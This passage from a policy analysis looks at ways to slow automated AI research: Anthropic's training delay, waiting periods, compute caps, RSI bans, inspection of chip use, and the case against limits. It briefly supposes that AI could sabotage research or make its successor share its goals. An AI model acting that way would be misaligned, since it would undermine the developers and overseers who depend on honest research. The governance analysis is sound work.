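The pretraining delay probably achieves so little because Anthropic's staff and agents continue their other research and keep finding better methods, which the delayed run can use when it starts. The delay may therefore make the company's next product six weeks late but hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger than the model's estimate.

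A waiting period does more because it applies to every new model. Each model starts doing research late, so its successor arrives late too, and the delays add up. During the wait, though, the agents run on the previous model, which is only slightly worse. At Anthropic's recent pace of 29 AECI points a year, a 60-day wait leaves the agents about 5 points behind. If each point adds 9% to research effort, as the engineers' reports imply, Anthropic loses about a third of its research effort. If each point adds 1.5% to 3%, as Naam's range implies, it loses 7% to 13%.

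The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland also assumes that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, which he calls generous. If the law covered only models with significantly greater capabilities, a developer could keep improving a model it had already cleared, in steps too small for the law to cover. Even under the generous assumption, a 60-day wait would gain about four months, far less than the year or two that Amodei hoped for.

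Outsiders can check very little of this. As Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. The delay was probably real, because Anthropic had already mentioned it in its October filing to investors, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Embedded evaluators could check the rest, but thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says companies are not giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

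### Pausing releases while research continues

The pause on general releases could widen the hidden gap between Anthropic's internal models and those outsiders can use, because researchers can use a new model after 14 days while customers wait until the pause ends.

In a similar case earlier in 2026, Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June and, by Amodei's account, probably gave up much of a lead of several months, Tech Trenches reports. Anthropic lost ground in the market, but its researchers still benefited from the model, and in March they were already reporting how much Mythos Preview helped them.

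This time Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times. That helps, but a release pause widens the gap between internal and public capabilities unless the company's capability researchers wait as long as its customers. If they don't wait, the pause protects the public from misuse of the model but leaves rivals and governments knowing less about how far AI has advanced.

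American officials might welcome a larger lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies delayed every release by an extra six months, Chinese developers would have less to copy, and the true gap would probably stay the same or grow. But China's leaders would have more reason to fear the unreleased American models.

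### Limits that would bind every developer

A company will restrain itself voluntarily only as long as it can bear the disadvantage, so several proposals would make restraint compulsory. The proposals differ in what they restrict and what an inspector would have to find out.

| Rule | What it restricts | What an inspector would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | use of new models for capability research | when training ended, and which model each agent runs on |
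| Minimum age for research models | use of all but older models | the age of every model that agents use |
| Cap on research compute | chips for AI research | what each chip is doing |
| Reallocation past a threshold | the riskiest automated research | whether the company has crossed the threshold, and where the chips went |
| Ban on RSI | AI that builds better AI | how much of the work people still do |

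Under Amodei's proposal, an agency could substantially lengthen the waiting period, and the government could block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Lifland supports giving the government power to block models but thinks such decisions would involve contested judgments, because nobody can yet assess the risks reliably. He prefers a cap on compute for AI research.

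AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only after some time, perhaps nine months, has passed since it finished training. At Anthropic's recent pace, the permitted models would be about 22 points weaker than the newest ones, a bigger gap than the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The rule would also delay when AI could sabotage research or make its successor share its goals.

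A compute cap would have to keep falling to have a lasting effect. If better software doubles the number of agents each chip can run every 4.5 months, a company that had to halve the chips running its agents could run as many as before after 4.5 months. Many discoveries also need little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 improvements used in training two open models and concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. But the compute needed for the more demanding improvements doubled each year, so a fixed cap would rule out more of them over time. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gains to a few algorithms whose advantage grows with scale, so counting improvements may also understate the effect of a cap.

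The Institute for Progress, where Fist and Khan work, proposes leaving companies alone until their automated research crosses a threshold for severe risk. The government would then give them incentives to move compute and staff from the riskiest research to serving customers, building applications or making AI safer. This plan directly addresses how companies divide their compute, and it would cost a company less than leaving chips idle, because the chips could still earn money from customers. But a company that expected automated research to win it the race would give up far more than it earned from those customers. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that slowing down would be worthwhile, but they recommend preparing now with measures that would be useful even if automated research turned out not to be dangerous.

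Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing AI development is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have introduced a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. In November, Casar also called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

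The effect of an RSI ban would depend heavily on how it defined the term. A broad definition would outlaw tools that developers use every day. Amodei points out that AI companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as speeding up calculations on their chips. If the ban covered only fully autonomous RSI, it would permit everything that has sped up Anthropic's research so far.

Any of these laws would need political support that has been missing. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans. Democratic leaders have called for a bill, and their party takes control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, but the White House may resist.

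### Telling research from customer service

Most of these rules work only if someone can tell what the chips are doing. A large training run is the easiest use to recognize because thousands of chips constantly exchange results, whereas a model that serves customers usually runs on small groups of chips. A device that recorded how much data the chips exchange could often distinguish the two without revealing anything about the model.

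Experiments are harder to identify because a small training run for research looks much like a cloud customer's. Reinforcement learning and research agents are also hard to identify because both use the same kind of inference that serves customers.

Inspectors would therefore need business records as well. They could add up the compute behind customers' bills and known training runs and treat the rest as research, but small errors would matter. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so a 5% error would be 85,000. If the company's research agents used 4% of its compute, which is Dean's guess, they would have used only 68,000 in total. A developer could also set up a separate company that did AI research as a paying customer. To catch this, inspectors might have to read what customers ask the models to do, which would seriously intrude on other customers' privacy.

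Checking which models do research should be easier than checking how many chips they use. An inspector could compare a digital fingerprint of each running model with a list of approved ones. But the inspector would still have to know which jobs were research, so people inside the company would remain important. Evaluators there can ask a team why it is running a job, and staff can report a false answer. Chan and colleagues compare embedded auditors to the inspectors the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at American power plants.

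Rival states are unlikely to give each other's inspectors that much access. *Verifying international agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes six layers of checks, including security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them and whistleblower programs. Engineers have not yet built much of this technology or tested it against a determined cheat. Until they do, two states could probably verify a limit on giant training runs much better than a limit on research agents.

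### The case against limits

Slower AI research would delay its benefits. Amodei himself thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if those cures were delayed by a few months, they would come too late for some patients. The Institute for Progress plan would reduce this loss by making more compute available for existing models, but those models may not be good enough to find the cures.

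Governments could also abuse the power to limit research. Chan and colleagues warn that under badly designed rules, a government could slow every company except one it favors. The danger would be greatest if officials could block a model based on secret evidence, which is why Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions.

Smaller companies fear that a slowdown would protect the leaders. David Bellamy works at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, which he estimates is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), he predicts that after an industry-wide freeze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies made an illegal deal to slow down. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing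 Agreements* that courts could treat such a deal as competitors agreeing to restrict output, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Companies that want to slow down together may therefore need a new law first.

Bellamy's objection applies to a freeze on everyone. A limit on only the most advanced developers would help smaller ones catch up, but it would also help developers in countries that ignored it. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian found that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. She argues that fear of losing makes people overreact to weak evidence that China is catching up.

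ChinaTalk thinks that the United States would lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it, if it limited compute or automated research. Chinese developers would have less to copy, and each step up in capability takes several times more compute, so American companies could give up a large share of their compute and lose less of their lead than the size of the cut suggests. If Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind without American work to learn from, the United States could pause for roughly that long at most before they caught up. That would just cover the lower end of Amodei's year or two. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, which the United States could not sustain without an agreement with China.
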